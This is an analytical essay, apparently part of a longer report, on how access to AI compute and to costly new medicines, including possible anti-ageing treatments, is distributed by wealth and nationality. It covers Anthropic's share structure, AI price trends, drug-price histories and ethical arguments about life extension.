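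AI compute is distributed even more unevenly among countries than among companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries, with nearly four fifths of the world's people, have the remaining 18 per cent. Per person, the United States has about 70 times as much as those countries.

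A student in Nairobi can send a question to a data centre in Virginia, so the figure doesn't mean that an American gets 70 times as much use out of AI. The figure matters more for a government that wants a service its own courts can regulate, or one that a foreign government cannot switch off.

### Who owns the AI companies, and who votes

Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies whose shares anyone with a brokerage account can buy. OpenAI's largest disclosed charitable owner is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that also controls the business. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140 billion of this was shares and the rest was rights to receive more. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every 4,000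 it held. Shares in a private company are hard to spend, but the public has yet to receive most of the potential benefit from this ownership.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at 83 dollars each. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before going public, describes five classes of stock. Some carry a claim on profits and some carry votes, but only Class A carries both.

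| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
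| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however many Class A shares exist. It therefore decides most questions that go to a general vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If all the other shareholders wanted Anthropic to sell its restricted models to any paying customer, the founders could outvote them by 0.2 percentage points. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

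Anthropic's co-founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they owned roughly an eighth of the company. They could give away 98 per cent of their shares, more than they have pledged, and still keep the controlling vote.

Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price and carried no votes. The public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share by selling about 7 per cent of the company, about half the size of Amazon's stake.

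The trust is, at least formally, a check on Anthropic's founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and it elects most of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

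The listing spread the income from Anthropic a little more widely but left control where it was. Other technology companies have done much the same. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A citizen who buys shares to have a say over AI would usually not get one. Investors accept multiple classes partly because such companies have done well. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

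Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic because they supply its chips and sell its models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. All three also sell their own AI. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

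Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own need for chips, or that of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. It faces this risk even though it has $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. A startup renting a few hundred chips is in a much weaker position.

### Who holds the data

Ownership of data is harder to measure than ownership of chips, because any number of companies can hold copies of the same web page. Data gives a company an advantage when others can't copy it. Google and Meta have their users' searches, posts and clicks, and Epoch AI notes that both attribute recent growth in their advertising businesses partly to AI. Much of that AI predicts what a user will look at next, which would be difficult for a rival without the same records.

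Records of how people use AI are also valuable, since developers can use them to find where their models fail. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI studied how people use ChatGPT using the metadata of 8.3 million messages (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is a large sample for a researcher but less than one message for every hundred OpenAI users.

A company that sells AI through another company's cloud gives the cloud company some of this advantage. Anthropic's prospectus says that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Small firms that build products on a large company's model face a similar problem and have less power to negotiate.

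### What AI costs

The estimate that AI prices fall 13-fold a year comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on each test at different dates over about three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

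The rate depends on the test. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one group of researchers who found a yearly fall of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another, and a second group whose estimates ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. Prices are clearly falling, but the figure of 13 is a rough average.

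Some of the fall in price could be due to subsidy, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. He noted that investors have let AI companies run large losses, on a scale that wasn't possible for companies selling earlier technologies. Subsidy probably affects the exact rate of decline but doesn't change the overall result much. Even if OpenAI sold Luna for a fifth of what it cost to run, and had sold o3 at full cost, the underlying cost would have fallen about 145-fold.

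A more serious limitation is that reaching a test score is different from finishing a piece of work. Another commenter, who writes as Mira, pointed out that people who use AI for real work also pay for failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result. Those costs probably fall more slowly, and they may favour people who are already well off. If an AI model drafts a contract for a few cents, a large firm can have a lawyer read it before signing, but a tenant with no lawyer has to trust it or guess which clauses are wrong.

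Falling prices are also weak evidence of access to the newest models, because they are measured at a fixed level of performance while the best level keeps rising. *The Price of Progress* found that running the leading models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so a task can cost more even when each token costs less. Suppose the best model completes a task for 1 dollar today. If both trends continue, using the lower figure for the leading models, then in two years the same performance will cost about half a cent, and a task will cost 9 dollars on the best model available then. The poorest users will be able to get today's best performance for far less money, but using the newest model will cost over 1,000 times as much.

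Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears. Roodman and Bye found that they initially fall by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later by 32 per cent a quarter, or about 5-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

In July 2026, the cost per task of strong AI models varied about tenfold. Claude Fable 5 cost close to $3 per task in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while two models from Meta and SpaceX's AI division that scored nearly as well cost 25 to 30 cents, according to Dawan Africa's *The AI Duopoly Just Died* (2026). At the token prices of Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, a task with 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $2.80.

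These sums are small for an occasional user but add up for someone who relies on AI all day. At 20 tasks a day for 250 working days, a year's use would cost about 15,000 dollars at 3 dollars a task, or about 1,400 dollars at 27.5 cents. An employer who pays a programmer 150,000 dollars might readily add 15,000 dollars for AI, but many households in rich countries and nearly all in poor ones could not afford it.

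Monthly subscriptions make the cost easier to predict but don't remove it. At these prices, a 20-dollar monthly subscription would pay for about seven of the expensive tasks or about 73 of the cheap ones. The company can offer more without losing money only if many subscribers use less than they pay for, which is why heavy users tend to run into limits or need a more expensive plan.

Still, rich customers in the July comparison paid ten times as much for a fairly small gain in measured ability, which suggests they were not buying a very different product. People who will not pay can also use open-weight models. The best of these have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to the index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. The average gap was similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So far, price limits how much people can use the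 best AI much more than it limits their access to good AI.

### How much AI each person gets

User counts don't show this difference in amounts. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and OpenAI's billion users make ChatGPT one of the most widely used products in the world. But a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe and a company that runs a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) each count as one user.

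In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of its December total was the equivalent of about 870,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or one for roughly every 1,150 users. That is enough only because most people use a chatbot for a few minutes at a time. If everyone wanted an agent working for them all day, OpenAI would have to ration capacity, and companies usually ration by price.

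Stewart also describes an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running at once. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents use models that need little computing. If each agent used a model that needed ten times as much, the same chips could support only about 200 million agents. That would be enough for one person in 40 to have an agent, or for a small number of companies to have millions each.

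I would expect inequality in AI use to take mainly this form.

A wealthy customer's advantage comes more from having a hundred AI assistants than from having a smarter one. Each assistant can work on a different part of a problem or try a different solution to the same one. At 3 dollars per task, a hedge fund with a budget of 1 million dollars could run more than 300,000 tasks, while a household with 100 dollars could run 33.

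Revenue is a poor measure of how much people use AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Several of those firms give away open-weight models and earn money indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, so their AI revenue may understate how much people in China use AI.

### Restrictions that money only partly overcomes

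Some customers who can afford the strongest models still can't get them. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, costs no more than Fable, but customers need a suitable purpose in security or biomedical research to qualify. A modest university laboratory might therefore get access, while a billionaire without such a purpose would not. Wealth probably helps indirectly, since a large organisation has staff who can prepare an application and lobby for it. But the restriction exists because the model could help attackers, so it would make sense even if everyone had the same income.

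Employment also affects access, because people who build AI can use a great deal of it at their employer's expense. Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, and an engineer there may have far more access than a much richer person elsewhere.

Nationality is the main barrier to buying AI chips. The United States limits which ones companies may sell to China, and China's largest technology firms cannot overcome this just by offering more money. This barrier changes with American policy. Official exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, paused after the government tightened the rules. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200.

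Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

Money buys some ways around the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

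Smuggling may also explain why Epoch AI's figures for China seem inconsistent. Its count of chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent, half the share it estimates from customs records. If the world total was about 20 million, adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise the Chinese share to more than 8 per cent.

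Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. This does not break the limits on exports to China, and Epoch AI's count of the chips these companies own does not include rented ones. Renting abroad and buying smuggled servers both take money and connections, so a rule based on nationality can most affect the people in the restricted country who have the least of these, such as a student or a small firm that can do neither.

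## Medical records: how costly treatments have reached poorer people

Medicine has a longer record than AI of what happens to people who can't afford a new product at first. HIV drugs that cost over $10,000 a year in 2000 now cost $35 a year in poor countries, while some gene therapies cost as much as they did at launch. Life extension has no such record yet. Liu Youshuo, who directs an institute for research on ageing at China's Central South University, told China News Weekly in *A Theoretical Lifespan of 101* (2026) that there is no conclusive evidence of any drug slowing human ageing.

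### Ageing research in late 2026

The most ambitious method now in human trials is partial cellular reprogramming. It switches on a few genes in old cells to restore some features of young ones, but stops before the cells lose their identity as nerve, skin or liver cells. The Boston company Life Biosciences is testing ER-100, a treatment of this kind, on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A doctor injects the eye with a virus carrying three genes. These genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so the patient can switch them off by stopping the drug if something goes wrong, as Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first*.

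The company presented its first results in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that three patients had received the treatment, which appeared safe, and that two had early signs of better vision. *"Rejuvenation" Therapy Used in Humans for the First Time* (DeepTech, 2026) notes that all three had the lowest dose and that the results go up to day 56. Scores on visual field tests vary from one visit to the next, so two improvements out of three could easily be chance. The trial will take up to 18 people, mainly to check safety. Some researchers fear that reprogramming could turn cells cancerous. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation at this point, so even complete success would produce only a glaucoma treatment.

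Older drugs have stronger evidence, but it comes from mice. Rapamycin, which doctors give to kidney transplant patients to prevent rejection, is one of several drugs that lengthen mouse lives in an American testing programme. Researchers in that programme modelled its possible effect on a woman with a life expectancy of about 81. In their model, curing either cancer or heart disease at 50 would raise that to about 85, curing cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes together would raise it to about 95, and rapamycin would raise it to 101. No human trial supports the rapamycin figure, and China News Weekly notes that the drug can suppress the immune system and disturb metabolism.

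Trials in people are mostly short and measure something other than length of life. In *REPROGRAM*, a trial unrelated to ER-100, 60 adults over 70 will receive one of three compounds for three weeks, and researchers will count the worn-out cells in their fat. In another trial, described in the review *Rewinding the Clock*, a relative of rapamycin improved older people's response to a flu vaccine. The same review considers the diabetes drug metformin the closest to use against ageing. The TAME trial is designed to test whether metformin delays death, heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline. But metformin may also hold back fitness and muscle growth in healthy older people, according to *Insights into the therapeutic strategies for aging and aging-associated diseases*. Some longevity clinics already sell injections of peptides (short chains of amino acids), but the claim that these lengthen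 life is unproven, according to *Life-extending peptides are likely not around the corner* (Fattorini, 2026).

Researchers may find a way to learn sooner whether a life-extending treatment works. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study in which male mice received one of four life-extending drugs or a restricted diet. Eight months later, the treated mice had a distinctive mix of small molecules in their tissues, well before any difference in survival appeared. If the same were true of people, a trial might take a few years instead of several decades.

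Much of the money for anti-ageing research comes from technology fortunes. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) lists Google co-founder Larry Page, who started the research company Calico, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who invested in Retro Biosciences. Altos Labs began with $3 billion, part of it reportedly from Jeff Bezos. NewLimit, co-founded by Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong, has raised another $435 million and plans its first human trial, of a liver treatment, for 2027. Its lead investor was Peter Thiel's co-founded firm Founders Fund, according to Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*. Public money has mostly gone elsewhere. The US National Institutes of Health spends nearly 20 times as much on cancer research as on the biology of ageing, according to Freethink.

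If one of these companies succeeds, its owners will set the first price. Past medicines give some idea of how that price could later change.

### HIV drugs after 2000

In the late 1990s, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for people who could get them. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000, according to the medical charity MSF in *Untangling the Web* (2016). The history *A Dollar A Day* divides the subsequent fall in price into three stages. Activists first persuaded drug companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects, which cut the cost to about $1,000 by 2001. Generic competition cut it to about $350 by 2003, and further intervention in the generic market to $140 by 2005.

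In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug AIDS combination to charities for $350 a year and to governments for $600 (MSF, 2004). Cipla could copy the drugs because Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. The same drugs cost $10,400 a year in the United States, according to The Scientist's *Pressure for cheaper AIDS drugs increases*. Cipla's price for charities was about a thirtieth of that, so manufacturing can have accounted for only a small part of what American patients and insurers were paying.

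Prices have since fallen another tenfold, but this took 25 years. In *First-line ART drops below US $45 a year for low-income countries*, HIV i-Base reports that Indian manufacturers agreed with donors in 2017 to cap the price of a newer one-pill combination at about $75 a year, and that about 19 million people in low-income countries were taking it by 2023. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the HIV treatment in poor countries, combines many governments' orders and asks manufacturers to compete for them. A manufacturer that wins can run a large factory at full capacity and accept a small profit on each bottle. The Global Fund (2023) got the price below $45 in this way, and by February 2026 it was $35, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an American group that campaigns for the fund.

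Even after the price fell to $350 and later to $35, someone still had to pay for the pills, test people, train nurses and keep clinics open. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that AIDS deaths peaked in 2004, three years after Cipla's offer. Large donor programmes were only starting then.

Poor countries also received older drugs. Around 2008, when the cheapest combination cost $87 a year, the World Health Organization was recommending a less toxic regimen that had been standard in the West for five years. That regimen cost two to 11 times as much, according to an earlier edition of MSF's *Untangling the Web*.

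The price did not fall everywhere. In the United States, the average list price of the recommended first treatments had risen to about $36,000 a year by 2018. Insurers and public programmes paid most of it. The companies could accept very low prices in Africa because they had few sales there to lose and could keep charging Americans far more.

The HIV-prevention injection lenacapavir shows how much faster costly treatments can now reach poorer people. The branded product costs around $28,000 a year, but generic manufacturers are due to supply it for about $40 in 120 countries by 2027, according to Radar Africa's *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*. That would be two years after American regulators approved it for prevention. However, the generic licence excludes Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, which all hosted trials of the drug. People in middle-income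 countries can end up with the worst terms, because their governments are too rich to qualify for the lowest price but still can't afford the highest.

### Hepatitis C, weight-loss drugs and gene therapies

Other treatments followed the HIV pattern to very different degrees.

| Treatment | Early price | Later price | Years between | What changed the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination pills | Over $10,000 a year (2000) | $35 a year in poor countries (2026) | 26 | Generics, pooled orders, donors |
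| Hepatitis C pills | $84,000 a course in the US (2013) | About $60 a course in poor countries (2023) | 10 | Licensed generics, bulk orders |
| Wegovy, for weight loss | $1,349 a month in the US (2021) | $349 a month for Americans who pay for themselves (2025) | 4 | A rival drug, copies, political pressure |
| CAR-T cell therapy for blood cancer | $475,000 in the US (2017) | About $50,000 for an Indian equivalent (2023) | 6 | Local development and manufacture |
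| Zolgensma, a gene therapy | $2.1 million in the US (2019) | $2.6 million for a version for older patients (2025) | 6 | No fall |

The price of hepatitis C treatment fell the most. Sofosbuvir, from the American company Gilead, cures most patients in 12 weeks, but it cost $1,000 a pill at launch. Many American states responded by limiting treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to patients with badly damaged livers. In 2014 Gilead agreed to supply Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, at $900 a course, and licensed Indian companies to make generics for other countries. Egypt later made its own generics, screened most of its adults and treated more than 4 million people. Richer countries outside the licence waited longer for lower prices, until a rival drug launched in the United States in 2017 at $26,400 a course.

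The cure for chronic hepatitis C can cost $60, but the World Health Organization estimated that only about a fifth of people with the disease had received it by the end of 2022, mainly because most did not know they were infected.

An advocate of anti-ageing research similarly argues in Fight Aging!'s *Knowledge is More a Barrier than Wealth* that rapamycin and some other candidate drugs already sell at generic prices, and stem-cell treatments cost a few thousand dollars, but few people know enough to judge them. This fairly corrects the idea that only billionaires can try such treatments. But no one has shown that any of them lengthens human life, so their low price is a poor guide to what a drug that did would cost. A company with a new, proven drug would have a patent and many eager customers, so it could charge a high price.

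The weight-loss drugs are probably a better guide to that situation, since they are new, effective and popular with people who can pay. Researchers estimated in 2024 that semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, could be made and sold at a profit for less than $5 a month. The American price has fallen by about three quarters since launch but is still about 70 times that estimate. Semaglutide's main patents expired in India and China in 2026, so generic manufacturers can now compete there, but the main American patents last into the 2030s. For a time, poor patients may be able to buy the drug more easily in India than in the United States.

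Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that often kills infants. Its owner, Novartis, justified the price by pointing out that a single dose can replace years of other expensive care. Insurers and health services in rich countries pay for it, usually at a negotiated discount, but most children elsewhere have no insurer or health service that will. For a time Novartis gave away about 100 doses a year and chose the recipients by lottery. Another gene therapy, Glybera, was the first approved in Europe and cost about €1 million. Its maker withdrew it from the market in 2017 after selling it for a single patient.

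### Why pills became cheap

Most of the price of a new pill pays for research, trials and profit, and very little pays for making it. A chemist who knows the formula of a small molecule can make an exact copy. Regulators require only a small study from a generic manufacturer, showing that its copy reaches the blood in the same way as the original. Pills also keep for years without refrigeration, and patients can take them at home. Once the patent expires and several manufacturers compete, the price drops towards the cost of ingredients and packaging.

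Costs are different for treatments that a laboratory makes separately for each patient, such as CAR-T therapy. A hospital removes a patient's immune cells, a laboratory alters them to attack the cancer, and the hospital puts them back and watches for dangerous reactions. Each batch treats one person and needs its own safety tests, so treating the thousandth patient costs nearly as much as treating the tenth. With cheaper labour and a locally developed product, the price in India still fell to $50,000, about a ninth of the American price. But that is many years' income for most Indian families, and there is no sign that the price will fall to $50.

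ER-100 and Zolgensma lie between these cases. Both use a virus to carry genes, and a factory can make many identical doses in one batch. But the amount of virus needed matters a great deal. An approved gene therapy for inherited blindness uses 150 billion virus particles per eye, while Zolgensma, which goes into the bloodstream, uses 110 trillion per kilogram of body weight. At that rate, a 70-kilogram adult would need about 50,000 times as much virus as one eye. So even if a reprogramming treatment for glaucoma became cheap, a similar treatment for the whole body might not become cheap soon after.

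A large market would spread development costs over more patients. If a company spends $2 billion developing a treatment, it must recover $2 million per patient from 1,000 patients, but only $200 per patient from 10 million. Gene therapies for rare diseases have few patients, but NewLimit expects ageing medicines to have many, since nearly everyone ages. If such a medicine is also easy to manufacture, the company could earn more by selling it to many people at a low price than to a few at a high price.

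Surgery depends on skilled people's time, which usually gets more expensive as a country grows richer. It can still become cheaper if surgeons do one operation very often. At the Aravind eye hospitals in India, assistants prepare each cataract patient so that the surgeon can move quickly from one table to the next. Paying patients subsidise the many who pay little or nothing. Aravind also set up a factory to make artificial lenses because imported ones were too expensive. Replacing several ageing organs would be much harder to organise this way, because a cataract operation takes only minutes and rarely needs repeating.

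### The existing gap in life expectancy

The 14.6-year gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest American men comes from *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001–2014* (2016), by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues. Chetty's team matched 1.4 billion tax records, each covering one person for one year, with government death records. At the death rates of the time, a 40-year-old man in the top 1 per cent by income could expect to live to 87.3, and one in the bottom 1 per cent to 72.7. For women the ages were 88.9 and 78.8.

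The gap was also growing. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women in the top 5 per cent. In the bottom 5 per cent, it rose by 0.3 years for men and hardly at all for women.

Some of the gap exists because illness makes people poor. Chetty and colleagues reduced this problem by using income from two years before they counted deaths and by leaving out people with no income. But someone whose health has been failing for ten years can still appear in the figures as a poor person who died early.

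Norway has universal public health care, yet its gap in life expectancy between rich and poor is almost as large as the American one, so the American gap probably doesn't just reflect care that poor people are denied. In *Association of Household Income With Life Expectancy and Cause-Specific Mortality in Norway, 2005–2015*, Kinge and colleagues (2019) studied about 3 million people and found a difference between the richest and poorest 1 per cent of 13.8 years for men and 8.4 for women. Norwegian care is not perfectly equal, and the poorest Norwegians may include more people who are too ill to work. Even so, paying for everyone's treatment evidently leaves most of the gap in place.

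Chetty's local comparisons suggest the same thing. Poor Americans lived about four and a half years longer in some areas than in others. They lived longer where fewer people smoked, but their lifespans were not significantly linked to measures of access to medical care. Those measures were fairly crude, though, and differences between places may not have the same causes as differences between rich and poor.

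Medical care makes some difference. In *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), the economists Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer studied 37 million low-income American adults, some of them in states that had expanded Medicaid. In those states, enrolment rose by 12 percentage points and deaths among low-income adults fell by 2.5 per cent, which implies that the death rate fell by about 21 per cent among those who gained cover. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a 21 per cent reduction is like being about 2.7 years younger. If the effect lasted for life, insurance might account for two or three of the 14.6 years among people who would otherwise go without it. This rough calculation suggests that smoking, diet, work, housing, stress and early illness together matter more than treatment.

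A newer study, *Association between Wealth and Mortality in the United States and Europe* (Machado and colleagues, 2025), compares wealth instead of income. It followed about 74,000 people aged 50 to 85 for around ten years. The richest quarter's death rate was 40 per cent lower than the poorest quarter's. Yet the richest Americans survived at about the same rate as the poorest people in countries such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. Rich Americans can buy nearly any treatment, so something about where people live must affect survival even among those who can pay.

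All of this evidence comes from medicine that cannot slow ageing. If rapamycin added 20 years of life, as in the mouse researchers' model, and only the richest people took it, treatment would explain most of the gap, however much it explains now.

### How a treatment for ageing would differ

The drug histories show that a very high launch price can fall to almost nothing within ten years if the product is a pill, competitors are allowed to copy it and someone organises the buying. They are weaker evidence that anyone would organise the buying of life-extension treatments. HIV was killing young adults in large numbers, and activists could point to people who would die within months without treatment. Ageing kills more people, but slowly and at an age when most voters expect people to die. Treating one person for HIV also protects others from infection, which gives governments another reason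 to pay. Slowing ageing would not protect others in this way, though it might save money on care.

It would also take longer to prove that a life-extension drug works. Doctors can tell from a blood test within weeks whether HIV drugs are working, but a trial that measures how long people live could take decades. The drug's patent, which lasts 20 years from filing, might expire before the trial ends. Until the drug is proven, insurers and donors could reasonably refuse to pay for it, and it would go to people rich enough to risk their own money on it. Once the patent expired, the drug might be cheap, but no company would have much reason to fund the trial, because competitors could sell the same pill. The TAME trial has already struggled to raise money for this reason, since the drug it would test, metformin, is generic.

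Many of the proposed treatments would have to continue for life. This can be affordable, since 40 years of HIV pills at $35 a year cost $1,400. But most people who stop taking Wegovy regain much of the weight, and 40 years of it would cost about $168,000 at its 2025 cash price. Lifelong treatment also makes patients depend on whoever pays for it. When the United States froze most of its foreign aid in early 2025, HIV clinics in several countries closed or cut their services, although the price of the pills had not changed.

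People who start early might also keep their lead after everyone else has access. Weiss told Congdon that many longevity treatments are preventive and build up over time, so unequal use could widen the gap between people over decades. Suppose a drug slows ageing by a fifth for as long as someone takes it, and two 50-year-olds would each live to 85 without it. One starts at once and lives to nearly 94. The other can't afford it until 65 and lives to 90, almost four years less, even though both take the same drug at the same price from 65 onwards. A treatment that reversed ageing would disadvantage latecomers less, since a person who started at 65 might be restored to the same condition as one who started at 50. Reprogramming, if it ever worked on the whole body, would therefore be easier to share fairly than a drug that only slows ageing, provided that people lived long enough to receive it.

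## Ethical arguments about life extension that only some can afford

Suppose a treatment for ageing works, costs 200,000 dollars and is likely to stay expensive for 20 years. A government could ban it until everyone can have it, allow people to buy it, or allow sales and also spend public money on those who can't afford it. Much of the ethical debate is about whether unfairness could justify the ban. A harder question is what the buyers and the state would owe to everyone else if the government allowed sales.

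### Denying a benefit to some because others can't have it

The British philosopher John Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, argues against a ban roughly as follows:

1. A longer healthy life is good for the person who has it.
2. It is wrong to withhold a good from some people merely because others can't have it too.
3. So unequal access is not enough reason to ban life-extending treatment.

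If a longer life isn't good, Harris argues, then the rich would gain nothing that the poor could complain of missing. He uses medical cases to support his other premise, that a benefit shouldn't be denied to some people because others can't have it. If twins have cancer and only one has a curable kind, doctors treat that twin. Hospitals transplant kidneys although there are too few for everyone. He calls this principle "no dogs in mangers", after the fable of the dog that won't let the cattle eat hay it can't eat itself.

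The twin and kidney cases both differ from that of an expensive treatment. Nobody can cure the other twin, but someone could pay for a poor patient's treatment. Kidneys are scarce, but nearly every country forbids patients to buy them, and hospitals allocate them by medical need, match and waiting time. The kidney case therefore supports allowing a scarce treatment, but not selling it to the highest bidder.

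Harris accepts part of this. He wants a just principle to decide who gets a scarce treatment, asks for "strenuous and realistic efforts" to share it, and wonders whether Europeans should feel wicked about performing many transplants while poor countries perform few or none. But he sees nothing wrong with people paying for their own treatment instead of waiting for the state. Whether he is right depends on whether a purchase leaves less for others. If clinics can treat only 10,000 people a year, each rich buyer takes somebody else's place, but if a factory can make as many pills as it can sell, a rich buyer takes nothing from anyone and helps to pay for the research.

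Harris's principle is close to the levelling-down objection, a well-known argument against valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose a treatment lets half of a population live to 160 while the other half lives to 80, and then it stops working, so everyone lives to 80. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this change was good in one respect, although it shortened half the lives and lengthened none, and many people find that absurd.

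Egalitarians can answer that they also value long lives, so they would still call the change a disaster overall. Derek Parfit (2012), who gave the objection its name, thinks this answer is not enough, because a theory can be wrong about what makes an outcome better even when its overall verdicts are right. On the priority view, the alternative he is known for, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This gives a reason to help people who will die at 80 before people who will die at 160, but no reason to shorten anyone's life.

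Larry Temkin defends equality by arguing against the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is in one way bad if the wicked prosper more than the good, even if nobody would gain from a change. Temkin also discusses Ingmar Persson's argument that the assumption also counts against the priority view, because the extra weight this view gives to helping the worst off is not an extra benefit to anyone.

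Governments can decide on a ban without settling this dispute, since an egalitarian who thinks the lost years of life matter more than the gain in equality will agree with Harris. But the objection only applies when nobody gains from equality. A ban on life extension might benefit people who couldn't afford the treatment, for example by stopping the rich from gathering more political power, and those benefits could in principle outweigh the lost years.

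### What the excluded lose and the treated gain

The American philosopher John Davis, who wrote *New Methuselahs* (2018), has tried to weigh the burdens of unequal access to life extension against those of a ban. His earlier paper *Collective suttee* (2004) compares a ban to the custom of killing a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, because people who could outlive the rest would have to die along with them. Davis points out that we don't usually take something from people who have more if this does little or nothing for people who have less. He thinks other people's long lives would probably place only small burdens on those who can't afford treatment, while a ban would take decades or centuries of life from those who can.

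One burden of life extension that only some can afford is that death might become worse for people who miss out, as Davis explains in the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*. If a woman dies at 80 and would otherwise have lived to 90, she loses ten years. If she also had a 20 per cent chance of getting a treatment that adds 100 years, Davis suggests counting another 20, for a total loss of 30 years.

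Suppose 100 people each have this chance, and 20 of them get the treatment. Those 20 gain 2,000 years in total, while the other 80 each carry an extra burden of 20 years, or 1,600 in total. Even if this burden were as bad as losing years of actual life, a ban would take away more than it saved, and the burden is surely less serious than that, since no one dies any sooner. The result is the same for any other chance, provided that the excluded had no better odds than average. On Davis's measure, though, a person with no chance of treatment carries no extra burden, which is odd because she seems to have the strongest complaint.

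The calculation also leaves out the power that the rich could gain from longer lives. Davis says that if they had extra decades or centuries to consolidate their advantages, the result would be far more unjust than today's inequality. He still opposes a ban, partly because it might delay a fall in the treatment's price like the one television sets had. Medicines have become cheaper less consistently than televisions.

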